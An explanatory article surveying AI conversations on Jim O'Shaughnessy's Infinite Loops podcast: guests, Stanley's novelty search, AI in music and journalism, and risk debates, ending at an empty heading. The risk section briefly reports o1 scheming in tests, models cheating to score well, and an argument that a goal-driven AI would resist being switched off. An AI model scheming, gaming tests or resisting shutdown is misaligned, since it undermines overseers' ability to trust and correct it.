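# AI on the Infinite Loops Podcast: Jim O'Shaughnessy's Conversations with Researchers, Founders and Writers

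## Who is Jim O'Shaughnessy, and whom has he interviewed about AI?

Infinite Loops is a weekly interview podcast hosted by Jim O'Shaughnessy, an American investor. He now runs O'Shaughnessy Ventures, which backs start-ups, publishes books, makes films and gives grants. The show covers subjects as varied as Taoism, hedge funds and psychedelic drugs, and artificial intelligence has been one of the most frequent since late 2022. O'Shaughnessy has discussed AI with engineers, start-up founders, academics, a science fiction novelist and his chief of staff, in addition to his episodes with Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI.

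O'Shaughnessy became known as a quant, an investor who picks shares by statistical rules rather than by his own judgment of each company. His best-known book, *What Works on Wall Street*, compares the long-run returns of such rules. Another, *Invest Like the Best*, is subtitled "Using Your Computer to Unlock the Secrets of the Top Money Managers". He had therefore spent his career using models to make investment decisions before he came to AI, and he discussed it on the podcast before most of the public took an interest. In October 2021, according to the episode notes, he talked with Kevin Zatloukal, a computer scientist and research partner at his investment firm, about machine learning, its biases and its uses in medicine, markets and sport.

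He has also had a stake in the industry. By October 18, 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had announced him as executive chair of its board. He still chaired the board in May 2024, and the following month the company named Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, as executive chairman. Stability AI's strategy in those years relied on open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers a model learns from its data, so that anyone can run and change the model. Developers of closed models keep those numbers private and let customers use the models only through the developers' own services. In February 2023, while he was Stability AI's chairman, O'Shaughnessy interviewed David Ha, the company's head of strategy, about the advantages of open models.

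O'Shaughnessy Ventures depends on AI too. Jean-Marc Daecius, its chief of staff, came on the show in February 2026 to explain how to run a company on the assumption that AI should do everything it can. They discussed uses ranging from filtering email to reinventing publishing, according to O'Shaughnessy's show notes, and Daecius believes he may be the company's last human chief of staff. The company owns a publishing imprint, Infinite Books, whose editor-in-chief, Jimmy Soni, discussed AI as a tool for writers on the show as early as April 2023. The company also gives fellowships of $100,000, and one fellow, Michael Dean, is building a system that sorts the craft of essay writing into 27 patterns and uses AI to give writers feedback. If AI lets small publishers and lone writers compete with large institutions, O'Shaughnessy stands to gain. He is open about these ties, and the show notes generally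 name them, but they affect how much weight his enthusiasm deserves.

### How the show works

New episodes come out on Thursdays. By May 2026 there were 322, totaling about 420 hours, with a median length of an hour and 17 minutes. *My Dinner with Andre*, a 1981 film in which two men talk over dinner in a restaurant, shaped the show, according to the notes to *106 Self-Help Books Distilled Into 12 Strategies*, an October 2026 episode with the mathematician Spencer Greenberg. O'Shaughnessy's team researches each guest in advance, but the conversations are unscripted. When Alex Danco, then a product director at the software company Shopify, returned in April 2025, he started on what everyone gets wrong about *Citizen Kane* before O'Shaughnessy could introduce him.

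O'Shaughnessy ends nearly every episode by asking which two ideas the guest, as emperor or empress of the world, would give to everyone in it. The question suits his purpose of finding out what guests believe and would like others to believe, but it does little to test whether they are right.

The tone is warm throughout. O'Shaughnessy likes to bring people back (Danco made his tenth appearance in September 2025) and often introduces guests as friends. In the Infinite Loops notes for May 2025, he described himself and the psychologist Todd Rose as "simpatico on… pretty much everything!" Some episodes include disagreement. His December 2022 talk with the philosophy lecturer Johnathan Bi included a stretch billed as a conversation between a pessimist and an optimist. He also spent part of an hour with Jason Crawford, who founded an organization to promote technological progress, on the strongest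 case against such progress. Still, listeners are unlikely to hear a determined opponent challenge a claim about AI.

### What O'Shaughnessy thinks of AI

The "Great Reshuffle" is O'Shaughnessy's name for the present upheaval in how people work, learn and do business. He was using the term before the AI boom, by September 2021, when he and the technology writer Packy McCormick applied it to cryptocurrency, basic income and the future of workplaces. In 2024 he described the aim of *Infinite Loops* as equipping listeners to navigate the Great Reshuffle. Introducing the venture capitalist Mike Maples that September, he wrote that he had built his own company on the belief that "the collapse of the old models presents enormous opportunities" to people quick enough to take them. By "models" he meant established ways of doing things. AI fits into this picture as a powerful new cause of a change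 he already expected and, on the whole, welcomed.

O'Shaughnessy has called *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the physicist David Deutsch, a definitive look at how he sees the world. Deutsch argues that problems never run out but that people can solve them by creating new knowledge, and that nobody can foresee knowledge that does not yet exist. The book is on the reading lists of at least seven of the AI episodes. In October 2026 O'Shaughnessy drew on it for a historical comparison, saying that nobody in 1900 could have predicted the internet. The comparison is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of mass unemployment or disaster, and equally of abundance, including any from the show's optimists.

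He pairs Deutsch with Joseph Henrich, whose *The WEIRDest People in the World* traces how Western psychology came to differ from that of most other societies. O'Shaughnessy uses Henrich to argue that cultures take a long time to adapt to a new technology. Drawing on both books, he is hopeful about where technology leads but less optimistic about the transition.

The practical advice that keeps coming up in these interviews is the centaur model, in which a person working with an AI does better than either alone. The name comes from chess, where human players teamed up with computers. It was a listed topic in the episodes with Ha in February 2023, the management professor Ethan Mollick that June, the engineer Bojan Tunguz in October and the essayist Rohit Krishnan in February 2024. O'Shaughnessy probably raised it himself, since four guests with little else in common are unlikely to have done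 so independently. His later remarks suggest that he expects the human to contribute discernment and taste. In the *Infinite Loops* notes on his October 2025 interview with the venture capitalist Jeff Bussgang, he wrote that one of the most important things they discussed was why these may become the most valuable human skills.

He also thinks the stories people tell about technology matter, and he funds hopeful ones. His company ran a fiction competition called White Mirror, in contrast to the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*, and interviewed the winner, a writer known as Tinkered Thinking, in Infinite Loops (2022). The company also gave a fellowship to Jason Carman, who makes short documentaries about start-ups. O'Shaughnessy described his films as the optimistic kind "our culture needs".

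O'Shaughnessy's concerns about AI are mostly about false information and who controls AI. In October 2026, he used George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to start a discussion with the investor Julie Fredrickson about invented history and what he called cognitive security, roughly the protection of people's minds from manipulation. He discussed surveillance with Bi in 2022 and "Big Brother" with Krishnan in 2024. In June 2023, the technology researcher Brian Roemmele came on the show to discuss why people need AI that runs on their own computers. These concerns are serious, and they are also the ones that open models seem best suited to address. As chairman of Stability AI, O'Shaughnessy had commercial reasons to find them persuasive, though he has continued to raise them since Parker's appointment.

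### The guests

The timing of the first AI episodes was lucky. On November 24, 2022, O'Shaughnessy and the pseudonymous newsletter writer Liberty RPF discussed the opportunities and risks of AI. Six days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. That training lets it write, answer questions and code. Several guests also took up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The main interviews that O'Shaughnessy conducted on AI from that point on were these:

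| Date | No. | Guest | Occupation | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 1, 2022 | 135 | Julia Bonafede | Co-founder of an AI-based asset manager | Machine learning in investing |
| Dec 8, 2022 | 136 | Rohit Krishnan | Venture investor, essayist | Creativity; the sentience debate |
| Feb 9, 2023 | 146 | David Ha | Head of strategy, Stability AI | Open models; weaknesses of LLMs |
| Jun 8, 2023 | 164 | Chen Qiufan | Science fiction writer | Fictional forecasts for 2041 |
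| Jun 15, 2023 | 165 | Ethan Mollick | Management professor, Wharton School | Everyday uses; education |
| Jun 29, 2023 | 168 | Brian Roemmele | Technology researcher | Locally run AI |
| Jul 6, 2023 | 169 | Richard Craib | Hedge fund founder | Crowdsourced market prediction |
| Jul 27, 2023 | 172 | Dan Runcie | Founder of a music-business publication | AI and the music industry |
| Sep 14, 2023 | 179 | Dror Poleg | Author on work and cities | AI, remote work and jobs |
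| Oct 5, 2023 | 182 | Bojan Tunguz | Engineer, Nvidia | What LLMs cannot solve |
| Oct 12, 2023 | 183 | James Pethokoukis | Policy analyst | AI as a general-purpose technology |
| Nov 9, 2023 | 188 | Roon | Pseudonymous AI researcher | Eight futures with AGI |
| Jan 18, 2024 | 198 | Alice Albrecht | Start-up founder, neuroscientist | AI as an aid to memory and creativity |
| Feb 8, 2024 | 201 | Rohit Krishnan | Essayist | AI for decision makers; regulation |
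| May 2024 | 215 | Grant Mitchell | Entrepreneur | New uses for existing drugs |
| Oct 31, 2024 | 240 | Scott Aaronson | Computer scientist | Quantum computing; human specialness |
| Apr 24, 2025 | 265 | Nathan Baschez | Founder of an AI word processor | Writing with AI |
| May 8, 2025 | 267 | Tiago Forte | Productivity writer | AI in personal life and work |
| Jul 31, 2025 | 277 | Sam Arbesman | Complexity scientist | Code, complexity and LLMs |
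| Sep 2025 | 282 | Sangeet Paul Choudary | Business author | AI and knowledge work |
| Oct 9, 2025 | 285 | Jeff Bussgang | Venture capitalist | AI in start-ups |
| Oct 30, 2025 | 288 | Kenneth Stanley | AI researcher | Innovation without fixed goals |
| Feb 5, 2026 | 300 | Jean-Marc Daecius | Chief of staff, O'Shaughnessy Ventures | Running a company "AI first" |
| Apr 16, 2026 | 310 | Alex Petkas | History podcaster | Ancient Greece and AI |
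| Sep 3, 2026 | 326 | Brian Chau | Founder of a news outlet | AI in investigative journalism |
| Oct 1, 2026 | 330 | Julie Fredrickson | Venture investor | The right to own and use computers |

Guest hosts conducted two more AI interviews in September 2026. Soni interviewed Ryan Resch, a former basketball executive, about data and AI in the sport. Nick Tawil interviewed Brent Seales, a computer scientist who uses X-rays and machine learning to read scrolls carbonized in the AD 79 eruption of Vesuvius. O'Shaughnessy's film company is a partner in a documentary about that project.

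Ten of the 25 guests in the table are company founders or investors, the largest group, followed by writers and analysts. Only four (Ha, Tunguz, Roon and Stanley) appeared as AI researchers or engineers. Most guests know AI as users, investors or observers, which matters for claims about what the technology can do. The 2023 interviews tended to treat AI as a topic in its own right, but by 2025 it was also coming up in episodes about essays, parenting and habit-forming products.

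Campaigners for faster technological progress often appear on the show. Besides Crawford and Pethokoukis, O'Shaughnessy has interviewed Alec Stapp, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation. Fredrickson advocated for Montana's Right to Compute Act, which protects people's right to own and use computers and AI tools. People on the other side of the argument appear much less often. The show had no guests known mainly for warning of an AI catastrophe from May 2023 to mid-February 2024, from late February 2025 to early May 2026, or from mid-August to October 22, 2026.

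Aaronson, who appeared in October 2024, was a visiting researcher on OpenAI's alignment team from 2022 to 2024. The team's task was to make AI systems do what people intend. He and O'Shaughnessy spent most of their hour on quantum computing.

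## What did guests say AI can do, and can it be creative?

When the management professor Ethan Mollick started his newsletter, *One Useful Thing*, in November 2022, he planned to write about a different management paper in every post. The arrival of ChatGPT changed his plans and, in his words, turned him from "an AI-skeptic to an AI-believer". By the time of his Infinite Loops episode, *How AI Changes Everything* (2023), he was using AI in his teaching and publishing practical guides to it.

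Mollick and O'Shaughnessy discussed unexpected uses of AI, how to get unusual results from it and how it would change education. One of their topics was titled "Prompt crafting is not the future". Prompt crafting is the careful wording of requests to a chatbot, and in 2023 many people thought it was becoming a profession. The forecast in that title has held up fairly well. In a later interview, Sana's *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation in the AI era*, Mollick described a move from chatty AI to systems that can run tasks lasting several hours. Users still have to explain such tasks clearly, but clever phrasing matters less than choosing the right task and checking the result. Mollick also speaks of a "jagged frontier", meaning that AI can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. He has remained a believer in AI, and in a Knowledge at Wharton interview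 looking ahead to 2026, he discussed how it kept advancing without slowing.

Bojan Tunguz, an Nvidia engineer and former physicist, is a quadruple grandmaster on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build accurate predictive models. In the episode *From Physicist to Grandmaster* (October 2023), he and O'Shaughnessy discussed which problems LLMs can't solve, how AI can extend human creativity and whether AGI is possible.

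Most lists from that time of problems AI couldn't solve are now out of date. One example is ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests built from unfamiliar puzzles. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), François Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on the second version of the test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the third version, it scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. The gap shows that a model's score depends partly on the tools around it.

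AI has made even more striking progress in mathematics. Scott Aaronson, who talked with O'Shaughnessy about quantum computing on the show in 2024, reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many puzzles. A month later, an AI research system proved a conjecture named partly after Aaronson. It found the proof on its third day of running, and Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

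None of this settles whether AGI is possible. A puzzle has a right answer, and a computer can check a proof line by line. It is much harder to judge whether a picture, an essay or a research idea is good, and Kenneth Stanley was interested in that kind of problem.

### Kenneth Stanley and the trouble with objectives

Stanley, whom O'Shaughnessy interviewed in *The Trap of the Objective* in October 2025, has long wanted computers to surprise him. At about eight he wrote programs that held simple conversations with him, and it soon annoyed him that he always knew what they would say. In graduate school he turned to biological evolution. Evolution had produced the human brain, with its 100 trillion connections, without anyone in charge, and he thought it might be easier to imitate that process than to reverse-engineer the brain.

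His dissertation introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that breeds artificial neural networks. It starts with simple networks and copies the more successful ones with small random changes over many generations. Some changes add neurons or connections, so the networks grow more complex. Other people then used NEAT to make art. Their programs displayed a set of pictures, each drawn by a different network, and the user chose which networks to breed for the next set.

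Jimmy Secretan, a student in Stanley's research group at the University of Central Florida, suggested doing this on the web, so that one person could continue from a picture another had bred. The resulting site, Picbreeder, attracted perhaps a couple thousand people. Stanley's team had no hypothesis to test, but they expected something interesting to happen and recorded every choice users made.

Stanley estimated that more than 99.99% of the pictures such networks can draw are garbage. Picbreeder's users still found butterflies, skulls, a planet like Jupiter and a car. Stanley bred the car himself, by accident. He was trying to breed more aliens from an alien face another user had made when the eyes began to slide down the face. Once they reached the bottom, they looked like wheels. He told O'Shaughnessy that he would never have started from a face if he had wanted a car.

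Stanley's team then checked the site's records to see how often this had happened. In almost every case, the picture that led to a striking discovery looked nothing like it. Stanley concluded that people could find things in Picbreeder only if they weren't looking for them.

That is a lot to conclude from Picbreeder alone. Its users could recognize a car because they already knew what cars look like, and Stanley acknowledged that human involvement was a big difference from evolution. The records also cover only how people reached the pictures they found, not how often someone who set out to make a car would have failed.

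A fairer test compares two algorithms on the same problem, one with an objective and one without. Stanley explained his idea for the second kind to Joel Lehman on Lehman's first day of graduate school, and together they developed it into novelty search. Suppose the task is to drive a simulated car around a racetrack. An ordinary algorithm rewards each network for how far it gets. Novelty search works as follows:

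1. Let each network drive, and record what the car did, such as where it ended up.
2. Score the network by how much its behavior differs from that of the other networks and from an archive of earlier behaviors. The usual score is the average distance to the *k* most similar behaviors: (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k.
3. Breed the next generation from the networks with the highest scores, and add some of the new behaviors to the archive.
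4. Repeat.

A network that drives the car into the first wall scores well the first time. After that, hitting the same wall scores low, and crashing somewhere new scores higher. Eventually the easy ways to fail run out, and the network can do something new only by learning to steer. Stanley reasoned that the car would end up driving around the whole track, although nobody had rewarded it for going forward.

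According to Stanley, novelty search, which searches without a goal, often finds a better solution to a problem than an algorithm designed to solve it. This bothers him, but he doesn't recommend novelty search as a general method because it can't guarantee a solution to any particular problem.

He explains this by what he calls deception, meaning that a step that looks like progress may lead to a dead end, while the step that matters may look irrelevant. The first computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes weren't trying to build computers. If someone had persuaded brilliant scientists around 1850 to drop their work on tubes and build a computer instead, he argued, we would have neither. Setting an objective works well enough for a simple problem, but nobody knows which stepping stones lead to the solution of an ambitious one, so it is better to collect interesting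 ones and see where they go.

Recent results in mathematics count against the broad version of this argument, because they make it hard to maintain that a system with a fixed goal can't be original. Settling a conjecture is about as fixed an objective as there is, and AI systems have now settled several, and done so inventively. Aaronson reported that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI proof contained a completely new construction. LLMs are themselves trained on a fixed objective, predicting text. Stanley could reply that mathematicians spent decades laying the stepping stones, often with other purposes in mind, and that AI covered only the last stretch. That would be consistent with his actual position, that some resources, but not all, should go to work without objectives.

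O'Shaughnessy didn't raise counterexamples of this kind. He had admired Stanley and Lehman's book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, for years, and he agreed with nearly everything Stanley said. He compared the argument to *wu wei*, the Taoist idea of action without striving, and to his own early research as an investor, when he combined statistical factors to see what emerged. About 99% of the combinations were worthless, he said, and the rest were astounding. He now encourages his staff to spend 30% of their time on whatever interests them. Before the interview he had asked his company's in-house AI what he and Stanley had in common. The system had been stocked with information about him, so it was not a fully independent source. Its answer included the line "you institutionalize serendipity", which O'Shaughnessy admitted sounded a little grandiose.

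He did report one objection: former employees had asked why anyone would put things together at random. Stanley said he hears this often. He replied that a person who finds an idea interesting is drawing on everything they have learned, whereas a person who plans toward a distant goal has to guess about a future they know little about. He added that the people behind famous accidental discoveries tend to have good track records, which would be odd if the discoveries were pure luck. This is a reasonable point, although well-known scientists also have more chances to make discoveries and get more credit for them.

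Stanley applied the same reasoning to AI safety. In a deceptive world, he said, measures that seem safe can make things more dangerous, so pursuing permanent safety from AI as an objective is risky. O'Shaughnessy agreed and compared this to treasury bills, which are the safest investment in the short term but, in his view, the riskiest over many decades because they grow so little. The comparison works only if failures are survivable, as when an investor who owns hundreds of stocks sees one go to zero. A technology that looks harmless may also turn out to be dangerous.

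### Fractured entangled representation

Toward the end of the interview, O'Shaughnessy asked about Stanley's newest work, a 2025 paper with Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and Lehman. It is about representation, the way a network builds its output from simpler parts. Two networks can draw the same picture but build it very differently, and Stanley and his coauthors think the difference depends on how each network learned to draw it.

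Picbreeder is well suited to studying this because its networks are small and easy to inspect. Each network takes the coordinates of a point in the picture and computes how that point should look. Every neuron also produces a value for each point, so researchers can display a single neuron's output as a picture.

The researchers took pictures that Picbreeder's users had bred, including the skull, and trained other networks to reproduce them by stochastic gradient descent. This is the standard way to train neural networks, including LLMs. A program measures how far the network's output is from the target, adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) to reduce the error, and repeats. The training succeeded in that the new network drew the same skull as the Picbreeder network.

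The skull from Picbreeder turned out to be neatly organized inside. One weight controlled the mouth, and changing that single number opened and closed it. Nobody had designed the network that way. Stanley described the inside of the trained network as a mishmash of meaningless blobs that somehow added up to a skull. He and his colleagues call such a representation fractured and entangled:

- **Fractured** means that the network handles separately things that belong together. A change to the left side of a face, for instance, has no effect on the right side.
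- **Entangled** means that the network ties together things that ought to be separate. A change to the size of an eye might alter the background as well.

They call the opposite a unified factored representation. Changing one weight at a time in the Picbreeder networks readily produced new pictures that made sense, such as variations on the skull, but doing so in the trained networks did not. Stanley connected this with an earlier finding from his group, which had used NEAT to guide a robot through a maze. The solutions from novelty search were about three times as compact as those from a search that aimed for the exit, though he said he wasn't sure exactly why.

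The hypothesis is that the same may apply to LLMs, and that poor internal organization could limit how creative they are. Stanley told O'Shaughnessy "We don't know," because large networks are much harder to look into, and he called the Picbreeder result a hint.

It seems right to be cautious about what the skulls show about LLMs. Picbreeder's networks differed from the trained ones in more than lacking an objective. They also started small and grew, and people chose among them at every stage. Any of these differences might explain why they were tidier. Most of the trained networks had one picture to copy, whereas an LLM learns from an enormous variety of text, which may push it toward concepts it can reuse. On the other hand, good answers don't show that an LLM is well organized inside, since both networks drew a good skull. The AI proofs suggest that a messy representation, if LLMs have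 one, doesn't rule out invention, but they don't show whether a tidier one would make invention easier.

O'Shaughnessy said he was "absolutely fascinated", but he didn't press Stanley on LLMs. He was more interested in what the idea meant for people. Stanley had suggested that the path someone takes to success affects what they can do next. Of two students with the same excellent score, he thought the one who explored independently probably has the more interesting career ahead. The idea is appealing, but an image of a skull on a computer screen is weak evidence for it. O'Shaughnessy said his company prefers to hire people who explore independently, described a diagram of branching paths he had drawn in his journal at 23, and urged Stanley to turn the idea into a book.

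### Writing, journalism and music

Nathan Baschez, a guest in April 2025, co-founded Lex, a word processor with built-in AI for people who want to do their own writing. He was also the first employee of the newsletter platform Substack. Infinite Loops (2025) lists "Lex: Your Spotter In the Writing Gym" among the episode's topics. A spotter stands by while a weightlifter lifts and helps when the bar gets too heavy. Baschez and O'Shaughnessy also discussed how AI is changing writing and whether it is time to rethink the article.

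The problem with the gym comparison is that readers can't see how much of the work a writer did. *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in August 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* allowed its opinion writers to use AI in their writing without disclosing it. Readers of those pages can't tell whether a writer asked AI to criticize a draft or to write it.

AI-generated writing may also be changing how readers perceive older literary styles. O'Shaughnessy discussed this in September 2026 with Brian Chau, founder of the investigative publication Effort News. Their example was *The Camp of the Saints*, a 1973 novel by Jean Raspail.

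Chau mainly discussed a different use of AI, which is finding information. Effort News uses it to search and connect millions of legal, financial and government records, far more than any team of reporters could read. One investigation traced the funding of a fund that supports "degrowth", the idea that rich economies should shrink. The fund's sources were obscure, so Effort News looked at what donors had disclosed about their own giving. Another investigation examined a mysterious network of discount gas stations in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

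According to Infinite Loops, people review the reporting and the final writing at Effort News. This is a useful safeguard, but a weaker one than having people do all the writing. A reviewer can check whether a document flagged by AI supports the story, but checking what AI overlooked is much harder because it would mean going back to the millions of records.

Effort News also publishes its null results, the investigations that turned up nothing newsworthy. O'Shaughnessy would probably approve, since he had told Stanley a year earlier that he wanted his company's own AI system to publish null results automatically in a public database, because people learn too little from what doesn't work. Effort News searches widely, so publishing null results also lets readers see how many searches failed for each one that produced a story.

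Some newsrooms have gone further than Chau. In *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (2026), Gretel Kahn reported on publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI to research, write and fact-check. Having AI both write and fact-check saves the most labor but is riskier, since similar systems may make similar mistakes.

Music offers the clearest figures on what happens when creative work becomes almost free to produce. Dan Runcie, who runs Trapital, a company that covers the music and entertainment business, discussed this prospect with O'Shaughnessy in July 2023. They covered whether the music industry could embrace AI, what would happen to music when AI got better, and whether the age of the superstar was over (Infinite Loops, 2023).

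AI did get better, and it now produces a great deal of music. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. But these tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. In a typical fraud, someone uses software to play tracks repeatedly and collects the royalties.

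So far, AI has made it far easier to release a song but no easier to find listeners for it. These figures aren't proof that people don't want music made by AI, though, because Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners seldom come across one by chance. The count also leaves out songs that musicians made with some help from AI, which may well be more popular.

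## How dangerous did guests think AI is, and should it be regulated?

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is one form of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), by contrast, hold that people should develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, with little restraint.

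Over the next three and a half years, O'Shaughnessy discussed AI's dangers and regulation with an OpenAI researcher, an essayist, the founder of a philosophy institute and a venture investor.

### Roon's eight futures

Roon is the pseudonym of a member of OpenAI's technical staff who writes about AI on Twitter, often as a joker. O'Shaughnessy interviewed him in November 2023 and ran the episode again in September 2025, when he counted it among Infinite Loops' conversations that he liked best. They discussed why AGI is possible and then went through eight futures that it might bring. The titles, which Infinite Loops (2023) lists, are mostly allusions:

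| Future | What the title alludes to |
|---|---|
| Neuralink Third Impact | Elon Musk's brain-implant company, and the merging of all human minds in the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion* |
| Simulation Theory | The idea that our world is a computer simulation |
| Dumb Matter | Matter without a mind |
| Balrog Awakened | A demon in *The Lord of the Rings* |
| Ultra Kessler Syndrome | A chain reaction in which debris from satellite collisions destroys more satellites |
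| The Tragedy of Taiwan | The island that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and that China claims |
| For Dust Thou Art | God's words to Adam in Genesis, about death |
| CEV Super Intelligence | A proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at |

Judging by their titles, the Balrog, Kessler and Taiwan futures are disasters. Tolkien's dwarves woke the Balrog by mining too deep for a precious metal, and it destroyed their kingdom. A reader could easily compare the dwarves to companies that chase ever more capable AI.

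The future based on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) looks like the clearest good one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that AI will probably kill everyone, proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and then act where those wishes agree. Nobody knows how to build such a system, and people who knew more and thought more clearly might still want different things.

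### Why Roon thinks doom is unlikely

Roon explained his views on risk in late 2024 to Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates* to warn people about AI. The full conversation appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *roon's Heroic Duty*. Roon thought AGI was very near. He said one could plausibly call existing models generally intelligent, since they beat him at math and wrote things nobody had written before. He would be surprised if AI companies did not build superintelligence.

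Shapira asked Roon for his "p(doom)", the probability that most of what is valuable in human life disappears. Roon disliked giving a number but settled on less than 1%. He would still sign the 2023 statement, which he called "not a very high bar". He said it would be "logically incoherent" to believe that a technology will change everything yet poses no existential risk.

His figure leaves out some outcomes he worries about, such as a military dictatorship that runs on AI, or one group of AIs whose values dominate for a very long time. If either became permanent, humanity would have lost control of its future. His estimate of existential risk, in the usual sense, should therefore be higher than his p(doom).

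Much of Roon's optimism rests on "alignment by default". An LLM that learns from human writing also picks up human ideas about how to behave. Developers then train it on people's ratings of its answers, which brings out a helpful character. As an example, Roon said Musk's company xAI had promised an alternative to "woke" AI, but its chatbot Grok sounded woke anyway because of the text it was trained on. He also discussed tests in which OpenAI's o1 model had schemed to reach a goal. The testers had told it to do whatever it took, and by his account it still misbehaved only about 1% of the time.

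Shapira thinks this relies too much on character. Developers reward a model for doing well on tests, so a capable enough model will do whatever scores well, including cheating. Training is also becoming less like real use. A chatbot does much the same thing in training as it does for customers, but an AI that runs a company can cause kinds of harm that never came up in training. And people behave well partly because others can gang up on anyone who doesn't, which might not work against a superintelligence.

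Roon conceded much of this. He agreed that enough pressure to succeed at a task, without guardrails, would probably misalign a model, and that an AI would need to be far better aligned than any person. Nathan Labenz, host of *The Cognitive Revolution*, raised another objection. He had used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, and he found it often "shockingly amoral", when it should have behaved well if good behavior came by default.

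Roon also expected rival AIs to keep one another in check, much as trading firms profit from each other's mistakes. Above all, he wanted the "good guys" to build powerful AI first, so that their systems could find and fix security holes before terrorists used them. He admitted this was "a delicate plan" that required great skill at every step. Labenz distrusted any plan that starts by dividing people into good and bad, because people who think they are good rarely question whether they are. He also asked how much risk AI developers expect everyone else to accept. If doom means that all eight billion people die, a 1% chance of doom equals 80 million deaths on average.

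Roon and Shapira also disagreed about what the Cold War shows. Roon sees people's repeated decisions not to launch nuclear weapons as evidence that institutions correct themselves, and if there were 20 near misses, he thinks perhaps they weren't so near. Shapira compared humanity to a poker player who wins a hand that he shouldn't have played. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% each year, the risk over 70 years would be about 50% (1 − 0.99⁷⁰), so surviving that long would not be surprising. This one case can't show who is right, and there is no record at all for superintelligence.

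Roon told Shapira that a worldwide pause was neither possible nor a good idea, because AI development was already in motion. He had earlier said that nothing could stop AGI, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *read the roon*, judged his arguments for going ahead "some good, some bad and many absurd". Roon does favor some regulation, and suggested international monitoring, public testing of what models can do, and agreements not to build certain weapons with AI. Shapira accepted that going ahead makes sense for someone with a p(doom) of 1%, so they disagree about policy mostly because their estimates of p(doom) differ.

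The show notes for O'Shaughnessy's interview with Roon a year earlier list the topics they discussed but not his questions, so they don't show whether he raised Shapira's objections. The same is true of the notes for his interviews with Krishnan, McCord and Fredrickson.

### Rohit Krishnan and the flash crash

Rohit Krishnan is an engineer and economist who once ran a hedge fund, according to Freethink's *Rohit Krishnan*. He returned to the show in February 2024 to discuss his book *Building God*, a guide to AI for decision makers. One topic was AI as a "fuzzy processor", a phrase that suits LLMs well. An ordinary program needs exact instructions and follows them exactly, whereas an LLM can work from a vague request but may give a different answer each time, and sometimes a wrong one.

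*Rohit Krishnan — Demystifying AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2024) also lists "The Flash Crash Scenario" as a topic. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a large automated sell order helped set off a wave of selling by trading programs. The programs weren't designed to crash the market, but they reacted to one another within fractions of a second. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day, and it recovered much of the sudden loss within minutes.

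AI could go wrong in this way without superintelligence or a hostile goal. It would only take many fast systems that nobody has tested together. This is also a problem for Roon's comparison with trading firms. Those firms were already competing under exchange and government rules, and their competition spread the crash instead of containing it.

In 2010, an exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to steady. Exchanges later canceled the most absurd trades. Similar measures for AI might include limits on what a system can do without approval and a reliable way to halt many systems at once.

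People who worry about catastrophe can fairly reply that both steps depended on special features of markets. Nobody can cancel a pandemic the way they can cancel a trade. Trading programs also don't resist being paused, but Shapira argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI with a goal would, since it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. Circuit breakers are worth having for today's AI systems, but they are less reassuring for the systems Shapira fears, unless developers can make sure those systems will accept being stopped.

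### Who should be able to run the best models?

Krishnan and O'Shaughnessy also discussed "Open Source, Closed Source & Big Brother". Supporters of open models fear that a few companies or governments will control a technology that everyone depends on. If anyone can download a model, no single company can withdraw it, censor it or watch how people use it. Outside researchers can also examine it for faults. O'Shaughnessy was still chairman of Stability AI when Krishnan appeared on the podcast, so he had a stake in open models.

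The objection to open models is that nobody can recall them. If developers discover a dangerous ability after release, people will already have copies, which they can retrain to remove safeguards. Roon told Shapira that at a certain level of ability it becomes "pretty irresponsible to open source" a model, and he expected Meta, which was publishing its best models at the time, to stop eventually. He didn't think one such release would guarantee disaster, because someone who wanted to build a weapon with the model would probably need a lot more computing power to retrain it.

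Roon's fear of an AI-run dictatorship is also one of the best arguments for openness, since such a regime would be harder to establish if its opponents had good models too. One compromise, which he said xAI intended to follow, is to publish the previous generation of models and keep the newest private. The delay gives defenders time to fix the software flaws that a new model can find. It helps less against biological weapons, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

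### Brendan McCord and the loss of autonomy

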